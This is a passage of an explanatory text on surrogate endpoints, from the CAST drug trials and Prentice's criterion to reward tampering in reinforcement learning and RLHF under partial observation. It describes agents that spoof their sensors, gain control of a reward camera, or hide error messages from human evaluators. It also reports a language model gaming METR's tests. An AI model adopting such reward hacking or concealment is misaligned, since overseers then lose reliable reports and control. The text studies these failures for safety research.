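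The trial continued with moricizine alone, as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators now looked for patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias and enrolled them 4 to 90 days after a heart attack. They stopped this trial early too, in August 1991. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) attributes this to excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest from arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

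### Three causal structures behind one correlation

Patients with more premature beats died more often. At least three causal structures fit this observation, but they predict different results from intervening with a drug to suppress the beats.

Suppose a heart attack leaves a patient with damage D. Let S be the level of the surrogate, Y the risk of death in percentage points, and A 1 if the patient takes the drug and 0 otherwise. In all three structures the drug lowers the surrogate by 2 units, so S = D − 2A, but the structures differ in what determines the risk. The table is for a patient with D = 10.

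| Structure | Risk | Surrogate on the drug | Risk on the drug | Effect of the drug on risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The surrogate causes death | Y = S | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Damage causes both the surrogate and death | Y = D | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| The surrogate causes death, and the drug also causes death directly | Y = S + 5A | 8 | 13 | +3 |

In the last row, the drug lowers the surrogate by 2 units, and each unit lowers risk by 1 point. But the drug also adds 5 points of risk by a route that bypasses the surrogate, so overall risk rises by 3 points.

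Without the drug, this patient has a surrogate of 10 and a risk of 10 in every row. Records of untreated patients therefore look the same under all three structures, however many patients they cover. Adjusting for known risk factors, as Lester and colleagues did, helps only to the extent that those factors capture the damage. The share of blood that the heart pumps out is only a proxy for damage. In the earlier drug example, adjusting for diet left most of the bias.

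Records of treated patients can also mislead. The CAST investigators later found that patients whose abnormal beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths than those whose beats were hard to suppress. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the gap was still about a third. Easy suppression was partly a sign that a patient was already at lower risk, so a doctor who saw patients do well when their beats disappeared might have wrongly credited the drug.

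More patients died in the treated group in CAST, so the drugs must have done some harm besides suppressing the beats, unless suppression was itself harmful. Removing a cause of death would have reduced deaths. If damage caused both the beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats alone would have left the number of deaths about the same in both groups. But the trial measured only the drugs' total effect, a rise in mortality of 4.8 percentage points. Their other effects killed nearly five patients in a hundred if suppression saved nobody, and nearly six if it saved one.

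One later analysis, *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide* (1991), found that late after a heart attack, the drugs raised the rate of death and cardiac arrest much more in patients whose attack had not left a mark called a Q wave on the electrocardiogram. This fits a drug effect that depends on the condition of the heart muscle, although subgroup patterns can easily arise by chance.

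### Prentice's criterion

In the year that the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for surrogates. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) states it as follows, with T for treatment:

T ⊥ Y | S

Once a patient's surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the outcome. Buyse (2008) lists the conditions that researchers check in practice: the treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must affect the true endpoint, and the surrogate must fully capture the treatment's effect on that endpoint.

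We can apply this to the table by comparing patients with the same surrogate. An untreated patient with a surrogate of 8 has a risk of 8 points. A treated patient with the same surrogate also has a risk of 8 if the surrogate is the only cause of death, so the criterion holds. The treated patient's risk is 10 if damage causes both the surrogate and death, and 13 if the drug does direct harm, so the criterion fails in those cases, as it should.

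However, checking the criterion requires knowing how many treated patients died, and researchers use a surrogate to avoid waiting for that. If they simply assume the criterion holds, they assume there is no direct harm. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* criticises an earlier proposal for breast cancer trials based on the criterion. By that proposal's calculations, a trial that used predictors of mortality would give nearly three times as much information about the treatment's effect on mortality as a trial that counted deaths. The critics accept the mathematics but think the criterion itself makes the strategy flawed. Deaths add only noise to what the surrogate has already shown if the criterion holds, but they are the only place where direct harm would appear if it doesn't.

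A less demanding approach estimates the proportion of the treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* uses the formula 1 − Δₛ ÷ Δ, where Δ is the treatment's total effect and Δₛ is the part that remains after adjusting for its effect on the surrogate. For the harmful drug in the table, Δ is 3 and Δₛ is 5, which gives a "proportion" of −67%. If the direct harm were 2 points, it would cancel the benefit, so Δ would be 0 and the proportion would be undefined. Buyse and colleagues add that estimating this proportion with causal methods requires untestable assumptions.

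### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) coined the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate and an improved surrogate leads to better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. They showed that the paradox can occur even when a surrogate meets the standard criteria, including Prentice's.

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed one of those criteria. *Informed decision‐making* explains that they wanted surrogates to satisfy "causal necessity", which means that the treatment can affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it affects. The harmful drug in the table meets this condition because it lowers every patient's surrogate, and only an effect on the outcome in a patient with an unchanged surrogate could violate it.

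Prentice's criterion excludes direct harm of this kind, but averages can still mislead. Suppose a patient's risk depends only on the current number of premature beats and always rises with it: 2% at 0 beats an hour, 4% at 10 and 40% at 50. Every patient starts at 10. A drug removes all the premature beats in nine patients out of ten, but raises them to 50 an hour in the tenth. The average falls from 10 beats an hour to 5, but the average risk rises from 4% to 5.8%, even though the drug affects risk only through the surrogate.

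VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, traced the paradox to such failures of transitivity, as well as to direct harm and confounding. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists the questions he suggests asking about any proposed surrogate:

- Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
- Might confounding explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together?
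- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

We can turn these into assumptions that rule out harm. If the drug never worsens a patient's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens a patient's outcome, and the drug has no harmful effect outside this path, then no patient can end up worse off. Each assumption compares what would happen to the same patient under different conditions. A correlation across patients is evidence only for the second, and only if no common cause produces it. In the last row of the table, the surrogate and risk have a correlation of 1 among both treated and untreated patients when each group is taken separately, but the drug still adds 3 points of risk.

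In CAST, the trial period gave good evidence for the first assumption, because the investigators excluded patients whose premature beats did not become less frequent, but it gave no evidence for the third.

Statisticians have also looked for weaker conditions. In *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, Ju and Geng (2010) suggest that for endpoints with many levels, it may be better to consider a treatment's effect on the whole distribution than its average effect. In the example with 50 beats an hour, this would reveal the patients who got worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test because they involve only observed data.

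### Validation across many trials

Researchers can also validate a surrogate without settling the causal structure. If many randomised trials have measured both endpoints, researchers can plot each trial's estimated treatment effect on the surrogate against its estimated effect on the outcome, and see whether the first predicts the second. Buyse and colleagues call this trial-level surrogacy. They distinguish it from individual-level surrogacy, which means only that patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.

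The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in drugs' effects on the outcome that their effects on the surrogate account for. A high R² is not enough to validate a surrogate. Suppose three drugs lower a surrogate by 2, 4 and 6 units, each unit lowers the risk of death by 1 point, and all three drugs also add 5 points directly. Their net effects on risk are +3, +1 and −1. These lie on a straight line, so R² is 1, yet two of the three drugs raise the risk of death. The line misses zero because a drug with no effect on the surrogate would still add 5 points. *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* describes Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes's requirements for a perfect surrogate: the slope must not be zero, no variation may remain around the line, and the line must pass through zero.

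Some surrogates have done well. Buyse and colleagues list disease-free or relapse-free survival, the time until cancer returns or the patient dies, as a good surrogate for overall survival after surgery for colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma. In localised prostate cancer, the time until the cancer spreads or the patient dies has also been a good surrogate. The table gives Buyse and colleagues' figures for four analyses.

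| Cancer and setting | Surrogate | Outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | No tumour found at surgery | Event-free survival | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, earlier trials | Time to progression or death | Overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
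| Advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Time to progression or death | Overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

The figure of 0.85 comes from an analysis that left out one outlying trial. Disease-free survival also has an advantage over premature beats as a surrogate, because it counts deaths, so a drug that killed patients would lower it.

The second row concerns "pathological complete response", meaning that the pathologist finds no remaining invasive tumour in the tissue removed at surgery. Individual patients with a complete response had later events, such as a return of the cancer, at 0.44 times the rate of those without one. But drugs that produced more complete responses did not predictably delay those events. Critics objected that the analysis had only 12 trials, that these compared very different treatments, and that it mixed types of breast cancer. These objections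 are reasons to doubt that the true R² is as low as 0.03, but they aren't evidence that the surrogate works. Buyse and colleagues reject the argument that the individual-level association is enough.

A surrogate can fail in this way even if it lies on the path to survival, because doctors react to it. Suppose 90% of patients with a complete response survive five years, compared with 70% of the others. A drug with a 60% response rate then gives 82% five-year survival, and one with a 40% rate gives 78%. If doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to everyone without a complete response, and this raises their survival to 90%, survival is 90% with either drug, even though the first still produces more responses.

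Something similar may explain the colorectal figures. In the earlier trials, patients whose cancer progressed had only fluorouracil-based treatments available. Later patients had more effective options, which could change how long they lived after progression. A validated surrogate can therefore stop predicting outcomes when medical care changes, much as tree rings stopped tracking temperature. It can also fail for a drug with a new mechanism, whose direct effects may differ from those of every drug in the earlier trials.

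According to Buyse and colleagues (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration treats complete response in breast cancer as "reasonably likely" to predict long-term benefit. The agency accepts this surrogate for accelerated approval but requires evidence on long-term outcomes before granting full approval. Buyse and colleagues call the compromise ambiguous, since nobody has demonstrated trial-level surrogacy, but clinically tenable. Patients get promising drugs earlier, but those who take them before the long-term results arrive bear the risk that the surrogate is wrong. Long-term evidence matters most for drugs like encainide and flecainide, whose harm became apparent only when researchers counted deaths.

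## An agent rewarded through a sensor

Designers train reinforcement-learning agents to get a high reward, which often depends on a sensor. If an agent's actions can affect the sensor as well as the world, training may favour behaviour that raises the reward without improving the target. Encainide and flecainide similarly suppressed premature beats without saving lives, but nobody had designed them to get a good result from the heart monitor.

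### An apricot on a plate

*Environmental goals*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an agent whose job is to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. As long as only a real apricot gets the button pressed, the reward perfectly indicates whether one is on the plate. A more capable agent might be able to fool the person with a fake apricot, take control of the button, or alter the connection between the button and its own input.

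The entry also describes a toy version, which nobody had tested when the entry was written. Hidden variables E1, E2 and so on describe the environment, and E1 is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complicated percept S, which stands for the camera, and a reward R. During training, the designer restricts the agent to a narrow range of actions that keep some of the hidden variables at zero. While those variables are zero, R = E1. Once the designer lifts the restriction, the agent can change those variables too, and some of their values give a reward even when E1 is 0. This reward is easier to get than the one for a real apricot.

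Two hidden variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose the person watches the plate through the camera, and E2 is 1 if a picture of an apricot is in front of the lens. The person presses the button if either variable is 1. Placing an apricot works 80% of the time, because some roll off the plate, and putting up a picture works 99% of the time.

| Behaviour after the restriction ends | Average reward (R) | Apricot on the plate (E1) |
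| --- | --- | --- |
| Place an apricot | 0.80 | 80% |
| Put up a picture | 0.99 | 0% |

An agent that has learned to raise R will switch to pictures, while one that has learned to raise E1 will keep placing apricots. Nobody could have told them apart in training, because the restriction held E2 at 0 and the same actions served both goals. The goal is unidentifiable from such data, however much is collected, for the same reason that a year of records could not show whether the sunlit thermometer responded to air or to sun.

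### Wanting the cause or wanting the data

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016) illustrates the same difference with strawberries. A teacher shows an AI some objects and says which are strawberries, but the AI receives only pixels from a webcam. The teacher is labeling the objects that cause the pixels. If the AI instead learns that "strawberry" refers to a certain arrangement of pixels, it may pursue its goal by holding a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

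The two agents can agree on every fact. After putting up the picture, both can be certain that the plate is empty. One assigns this outcome a value of 0 and the other 1, because their goals refer to different variables in the same causal model. Better inference about hidden states therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. This issue didn't arise in the tiger problem because the reward was defined on the tiger's actual position. In a real system, a device or person has to work out the state before delivering the reward.

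Yudkowsky specifies what a convincing solution would demonstrate, even in a toy setting. The algorithm would have a causal model of its environment and be able to learn concepts at any level of that model, including sense data. It would also be able to spoof its own senses, but would still pursue its goal in the environment. The ability to spoof matters because an agent that cannot fool its sensor will pass the test whether its goal concerns the environment or the sensor reading.

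### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to focus on the sensor. They analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations, and find that the agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter explain the argument with a magic box in their Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. The box removes the usual difficulty of measuring what people care about, so anything that still goes wrong comes from the way the number reaches the agent.

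Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. According to the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. According to the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number that the camera sees. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen lists the premises that lead from there to trouble:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
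2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost.
3. The distal hypothesis does not start out vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. The agent can find a cheap experiment to separate them.
5. It is possible for the agent to gain lasting control over what the camera sees.

The agent can run the experiment with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box displays 0.3 and the agent holds a sheet reading 0.9 in front of the camera. The agent receives a reward of 0.9, which refutes the distal hypothesis. This is the only possible result, because the number on the box can affect the reward only through the camera. Before the experiment, each reward was equally probable under both hypotheses, so even a million rewards would not have changed the odds between them.

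The agent then does whatever keeps a 1 in front of the camera. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would never have enough security, since more energy could always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference. In the interview, Cohen says that raising the probability of maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ would be enough reason for the agent to act. If such agents would also beat humans in a direct contest, as Cohen and Hutter assume, people would have no energy left to live on.

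### Testing the premises

The premises about experiments depend on how long the agent expects to keep collecting rewards. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and a test costs one step's reward. If the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability p and has H steps left after the test, the test is worthwhile when

p × 0.4 × H > 0.6

p has to exceed 30% when five steps are left, but 0.15% is enough when a thousand are left. This is why Cohen and colleagues include short-sighted agents among the remedies they discuss.

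The size of p depends on the task. Cohen thinks the argument fails for an agent that plays only chess. The hypothesis that winning brings reward is very simple, while the proximal hypothesis involves a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and some way of interfering with that computer. If each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior probability, 30 extra bits put p at about one in a billion, and the test would be worthwhile only with at least 1.5 billion steps left. A chess program would also struggle to run the test using only chess moves. But an agent that does economically useful work already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so the proximal hypothesis might need only 10 extra bits. That puts p at about 0.1%, which is too low to justify the test with a thousand steps left but high enough with ten thousand.

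Designers could try to lower p by showing the agent the paper trick during training and pressing a button that means "this reward is wrong". Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis can be amended to "the reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button", which is slightly more complex but fits all the data. He thinks enough such complications might make the hypothesis too implausible to test, and wants people to investigate this. He also says he has designed an agent that violates the premise about rational planning, although he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

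The argument needs one more assumption, about how the agent uses the test result. An agent that cared about the state of the world could treat the paper like the match under the thermometer and conclude only that the camera is easy to fool. Cohen's agent draws a different conclusion because it chooses actions by the reward it predicts they will bring, so it uses the test only to learn what predicts the reward.

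### Does reward become the goal?

One objection, which the podcast's host also raises, is that training a system with reward need not make it want reward. Many training algorithms only make an action more likely if a higher reward than usual followed it. The system therefore acquires dispositions that earned reward in the past, which may include putting apricots on plates, and it may have no concept of reward.

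Under such an algorithm, an action that the agent never tries is never reinforced. Suppose the apricot agent can now put up pictures but rarely does. In the simplest version of the algorithm, where the probability of putting up a picture changes at its expected rate, an agent that starts by doing so once in 10,000 attempts takes over 90 times as long to reach one in two as an agent that starts at once in 100. An agent that starts at zero never gets there. An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings doesn't have this protection, because it could work out, without ever having put up a picture, that one would produce a reward.

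Cohen accepts that a system could do a narrow task well without reasoning about where its reward comes from, but his reply concerns systems that have to handle unfamiliar tasks. A player who gets only 50 attempts at each new video game has to guess early what earns points, test the guess and then exploit it. Training for success across many such games would favour systems that do this, whether or not anyone designed them to. The objection therefore seems strong for a system that repeats what worked before, but weaker for one that figures out what counts as success in each new setting.

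Recent language models sometimes raise a score without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. This is evidence against the hope that trained models pursue only what their designers had in mind, but at least three explanations fit it. The model may have been planning to get a high score, it may have developed a habit of exploiting tests because training rewarded it, or it may have understood the task as producing whatever the test accepts.

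These explanations predict different behaviour in an experiment where the exploit no longer affects the score and the model knows this. A model that pursued the score would have no reason to use the exploit, while a model acting from habit might keep using it for some time. Counting how often a model cheats under normal scoring cannot distinguish the explanations, because the exploit raises the score whichever one is true.

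### When any reward could be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), asks what an agent could learn if it did aim for the true reward. They extend the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the state of the world, with a function that corrupts the reward. If the true reward in state s is Ṙ(s), the agent observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

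where the corruption function Cₛ can differ from state to state. In most states it may leave the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C turns every true reward into the maximum. The same notation covers a real case, a boat-racing agent that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

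Like the misprinted thermometer scale, corruption does not average out over repeated visits.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can do well if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Whatever policy the agent follows, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Regret is the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows which world it is in. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both for standing in the shower and for baking cakes. In one world, the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 1 for cakes, and in the mirror world they are the other way round. If the robot spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, it loses an average of f per step in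 the first world and 1 − f in the second. At least one of these losses is a half or more, and the worst policy loses 1 per step.

This result is unsurprising, since a reading that is compatible with any true reward carries no information about it. Everitt and colleagues' second theorem is more troubling because it assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that many states have high true rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward loses almost as much as possible in the worst case, and so does a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward.

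For example, take ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, where two of the states may be corrupt. After visiting them all, the Bayesian agent will usually prefer one, perhaps the state that shows 1. But the true reward there may be 0.1, and the state that shows 0.1 may have a true reward of 1. The agent would then get 0.9 less than it could at every step, for ever. It has the right goal and updates its beliefs correctly, but no further observation can correct it, because each state is the only source of information about its own reward.

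An agent can limit the damage from corrupt readings by choosing at random among the states that show a high reward. If 50 states show a high reward and 2 of them are corrupt, a random choice selects a corrupt one 4% of the time, whereas an agent that always picks the highest reading may select a corrupt one every time. The 2017 paper finds that this approach, called quantilisation, is more robust when states with high rewards greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

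### Feedback about other states

The better remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. The robot could ask about the shower from the kitchen, where its sensor works. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. In state s, the agent receives a report on the reward of a state s′ that may differ from s.

Their smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state can give false reports about any state, while the reports from the other state are true. Each pair in the table gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order, and a dash means the agent receives no report.

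| Kind of feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the true reward may be 1 in state 1 despite a lower report, or 0 in state 2 despite a higher one. Decoupled feedback rules out both possibilities, because any pair of true rewards other than (0, 1) would require false reports from both states, which the assumption excludes.

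The example works because the reports agree. If state 1 reported (0, 1) and state 2 reported (1, 1), the agent could not tell which report was correct. A report from a third state would break the tie. Everitt and colleagues prove in general that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if every state's reward is reported either by a state known to be safe or by more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of states that may be corrupt. With more than 2q reports, at most q are false, so the majority is right.

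Several training methods have this structure. An agent can watch an expert to learn which states are worth reaching, it can learn values from stories, or a person can occasionally evaluate a situation carefully for it. Each method can still fail in its own way. For example, an agent that learns from stories might find a state in which it hears only stories that praise it.

The theorem also requires the corruption to depend on where the agent is when it receives the report. This is plausible for a broken sensor that misreports everything while the robot is in the shower but works correctly once it leaves, though less plausible for human error. If a supervisor wrongly believes that showers are good for robots, the robot will get the same wrong report about showers in every room, and a majority vote will produce the wrong answer.

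### Tracing the agent's incentives

A designer can also try to remove the incentive to interfere. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) look for such incentives in causal diagrams that include the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable as a means to reward only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. In the apricot problem, one such path runs from the action through the picture and the camera image to the reward. A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one variable may affect another.

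In one example, an agent on a grid pushes diamonds into a goal area. It sees four nearby squares and gets a reward for each diamond it sees in the goal area. By visiting a special square, it can stick a picture of a diamond over part of its view. It gets the highest reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. It can then no longer see real diamonds, which is a disadvantage if it needs to see for any other purpose. If the reward comes from a separate camera, faking the diamonds doesn't have this disadvantage.

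In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy that defines the reward on the agent's belief about the hidden state rather than on its observations. The agent then uses observations only to keep that belief accurate. If the apricot agent's reward is the probability it assigns to E1 = 1, putting a picture in front of the camera doesn't increase the reward, because the agent knows what it has done. A consistent Bayesian agent also can't plan to fool itself. If it thinks there is a 30% chance of an apricot on the plate and then covers the camera, the probability it expects to assign afterwards is still 30% on average.

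Everitt and colleagues find that this works under several conditions:

- The observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent is making progress. In the grid, the view starts out clear, and trying to add a fifth picture removes all the others. A model that predicts what the agent will see next therefore has a use for the positions of the real diamonds.
- The reward function must read the belief correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in an apricot as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function built for one would encourage the opposite behaviour with the other.
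- The agent must have no reason to interfere with its own predictive model. An agent that expects its model to change may try to prevent the change, including an improvement by its designers. It loses this incentive if it plans as though its future selves will go on using the current model.

A similar method protects the code that computes the reward. The agent judges every possible future by its current reward function, including futures in which it has replaced that function. A plan to install a version that always returns the maximum scores badly because few diamonds would reach the goal. Everitt and colleagues stress that none of this helps if the original reward function was poor.

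When the sensor is a person, an agent's actions can affect its reward by changing that person's state of mind. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) describes a system that recommends articles and learns from likes. Suppose one article would get 4 likes for its quality, and another would get 2 for its quality and 3 more because it makes readers angry. A system that maximises likes chooses the second article, by 5 to 4. Under a path-specific objective, the system calculates the likes each article would get if readers' moods stayed at a baseline level, so it chooses the first, by 4 to 2. It has no incentive to make readers angry or to keep them calm, so their moods may still change as a side effect. The method requires a causal model of how articles affect readers, which is harder to obtain than a count of likes.

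### Training against interference

Arbital suggests the more direct approach of teaching the agent not to interfere. The designer repeatedly widens the agent's range of actions, each time opening up an easier way to get the reward without placing an apricot. At first, the agent receives an extra signal, Q, that indicates when it has faked its way to a reward. Later the designer switches Q off, widens the range again, and checks whether the agent still places apricots. The agent must also get better at placing them as its range grows, since otherwise it could pass by ceasing to learn.

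This is easier to try than finding a way to aim an agent at a hidden cause, but the training data leave the same ambiguity. The goals "get an apricot onto the plate" and "get the reward in ways that don't set off Q" lead to the same actions while Q is on, but not once the agent can also interfere with Q. Even if the training works, the agent may have learned only to avoid its own interference. In a remark on the page, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if somebody else tampered with the button. He is more hopeful that an agent aimed at the hidden cause would keep placing apricots.

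### Whose hidden variable?

Remedies that reward a hidden variable assume that the agent's model contains the variable people care about. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that it may not. People value things such as trees, friends and other people's happiness, which are variables in their own models of the world, inferred from what they see and hear. A system with a different and more accurate model may have no corresponding variables. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. An extreme example is someone who wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, when the system's model contains no ghosts.

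Depression is a more realistic example. A patient may think of it as a single hidden condition that causes her poor sleep, low mood and lack of energy. A system might represent the same symptoms as a network in which each makes the others worse, with no underlying condition. Both models could fit a survey of symptoms, but they make different predictions about interventions. In the patient's model, a sleeping pill improves only her sleep, while in the system's model it may also improve her mood. If she asks the system to cure her depression, its belief includes no probability of depression that a reward function could use. If the system used her model instead, it would have a target but would predict less accurately which treatments work.

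The objection is weaker for things like apricots. Apricots share a pattern that helps to predict what a camera, a hand or a pair of scales will register, so any system that predicts these readings well has some use for the concept of an apricot, even if it stores the concept in an unfamiliar form. Someone would still have to find the concept in the system, which is a harder version of the task that Shaw and colleagues set their robots.

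A patient with depression might accept that the system tracks her condition better than she does, just as she might trust an experienced psychiatrist over her own judgement. She would need evidence for that trust, such as a record of treatments that helped people in ways she can recognise. Training the system to convince her that she has recovered would not provide this evidence, because her opinion would then be another reading that the system could raise without improving her condition.

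## A human evaluator who sees only part of the work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's opinions of its behaviour. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use it because they have no formula for the true reward, but people can often say which of two answers they prefer.

The people who evaluate an AI system may not see everything it did. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was in front of the ball but had not grasped it. Someone who rates an answer from ChatGPT may not have seen the web pages that went into it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what reinforcement learning from human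 feedback (RLHF) rewards in such cases, and how much a better model of the evaluator would help.

### From comparisons to returns

In its simplest form, RLHF has four steps:

1. The system produces pairs of episodes, which are complete attempts at a task.
2. A person chooses the better episode in each pair.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a function that assigns rewards to what the system does, so that it predicts these choices as well as possible.
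4. They train the system's policy to get as much reward as it can from the reward model.

The total reward over an episode is its return, G. The usual assumption about the person's choices is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β × (G(a) − G(b))), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. She chooses at random between episodes with equal returns, and the more two episodes' returns differ, the more reliably she chooses the better one. The number β measures how reliable she is.

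Suppose β is 1, and she prefers episode a to b 88% of the time and b to c 73% of the time. Each percentage corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, so a's return is 2 higher than b's, and b's is 1 higher than c's. The three returns could be 3, 1 and 0, or 103, 101 and 100, or any other numbers with those differences. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best. So if she sees everything, enough comparisons identify the returns up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. Lang and colleagues credit this result to Skalse and colleagues. The rewards of individual steps can remain uncertain, but the best policy depends only on their totals.

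### Judging by what the evaluator believes

In Lang and colleagues' model, the system sees the full state of the world at each step, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as the lines of a log. From these she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to every episode that might have happened. She could calculate B with Bayes' rule, like the agent listening for the tiger, but the main results hold for any belief. She then compares expected returns. The expected return of a log o is

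(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s)

where the sum runs over the possible episodes s. Her choices follow the earlier formula, with B·G in place of G.

Standard RLHF uses the earlier formula unchanged, as if the evaluator had seen everything. If the same states always produce the same observations, with enough comparisons the reward model assigns each episode the return she would expect from seeing its log, called its apparent return. Training then favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, whether or not its true return is high.

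Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, which lets programs use the graphics card for calculations. An evaluator reads the log. The return is 1 for the driver alone, 11 for the driver and CUDA together, and −4 if the CUDA installation fails with an error message. The assistant can also suppress error messages. Hiding the failure lowers the return to −5, because the evaluator dislikes concealment, but the log then shows only the driver, as if the assistant had stopped after installing it.

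Suppose she thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely whenever the log shows only the driver. The apparent return is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. That is better than the −4 for a visible failure, so RLHF rewards the assistant for hiding errors. A visible failure would look better to her only if she thought a hidden one was more than 83% likely.

The table shows average returns from Lang and colleagues' formulas. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows only the driver.

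| Policy | True return (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | Apparent return | True return (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | Apparent return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA has an even chance of success, the assistant should install it and leave any errors visible, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator. If the installation fails nine times out of ten, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But the evaluator is so suspicious of a short log that RLHF favours trying to install CUDA with errors visible, because the evaluator can then see that the assistant has hidden nothing.

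Changing her level of suspicion would not help in this second case. If CUDA has some chance of success, but less than one in three, stopping is the best policy. Yet trying the installation and hiding any errors always looks better to her, because stopping produces the ambiguous log every time, while the hidden attempt produces it only when the installation fails and otherwise shows a success.

The problem arises because the evaluator's belief doesn't change when the policy does. An evaluator who knew that the assistant always suppressed errors would realise that every log showing only the driver indicated a failure. If success and failure were equally likely, the policy's apparent return would then be 3, the same as its true return. Lang and colleagues prove that the average apparent and true returns are always equal if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly about it, although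 they consider this unrealistic. An ordinary evaluator is more like the observer who interprets a heated thermometer as if nobody had touched it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

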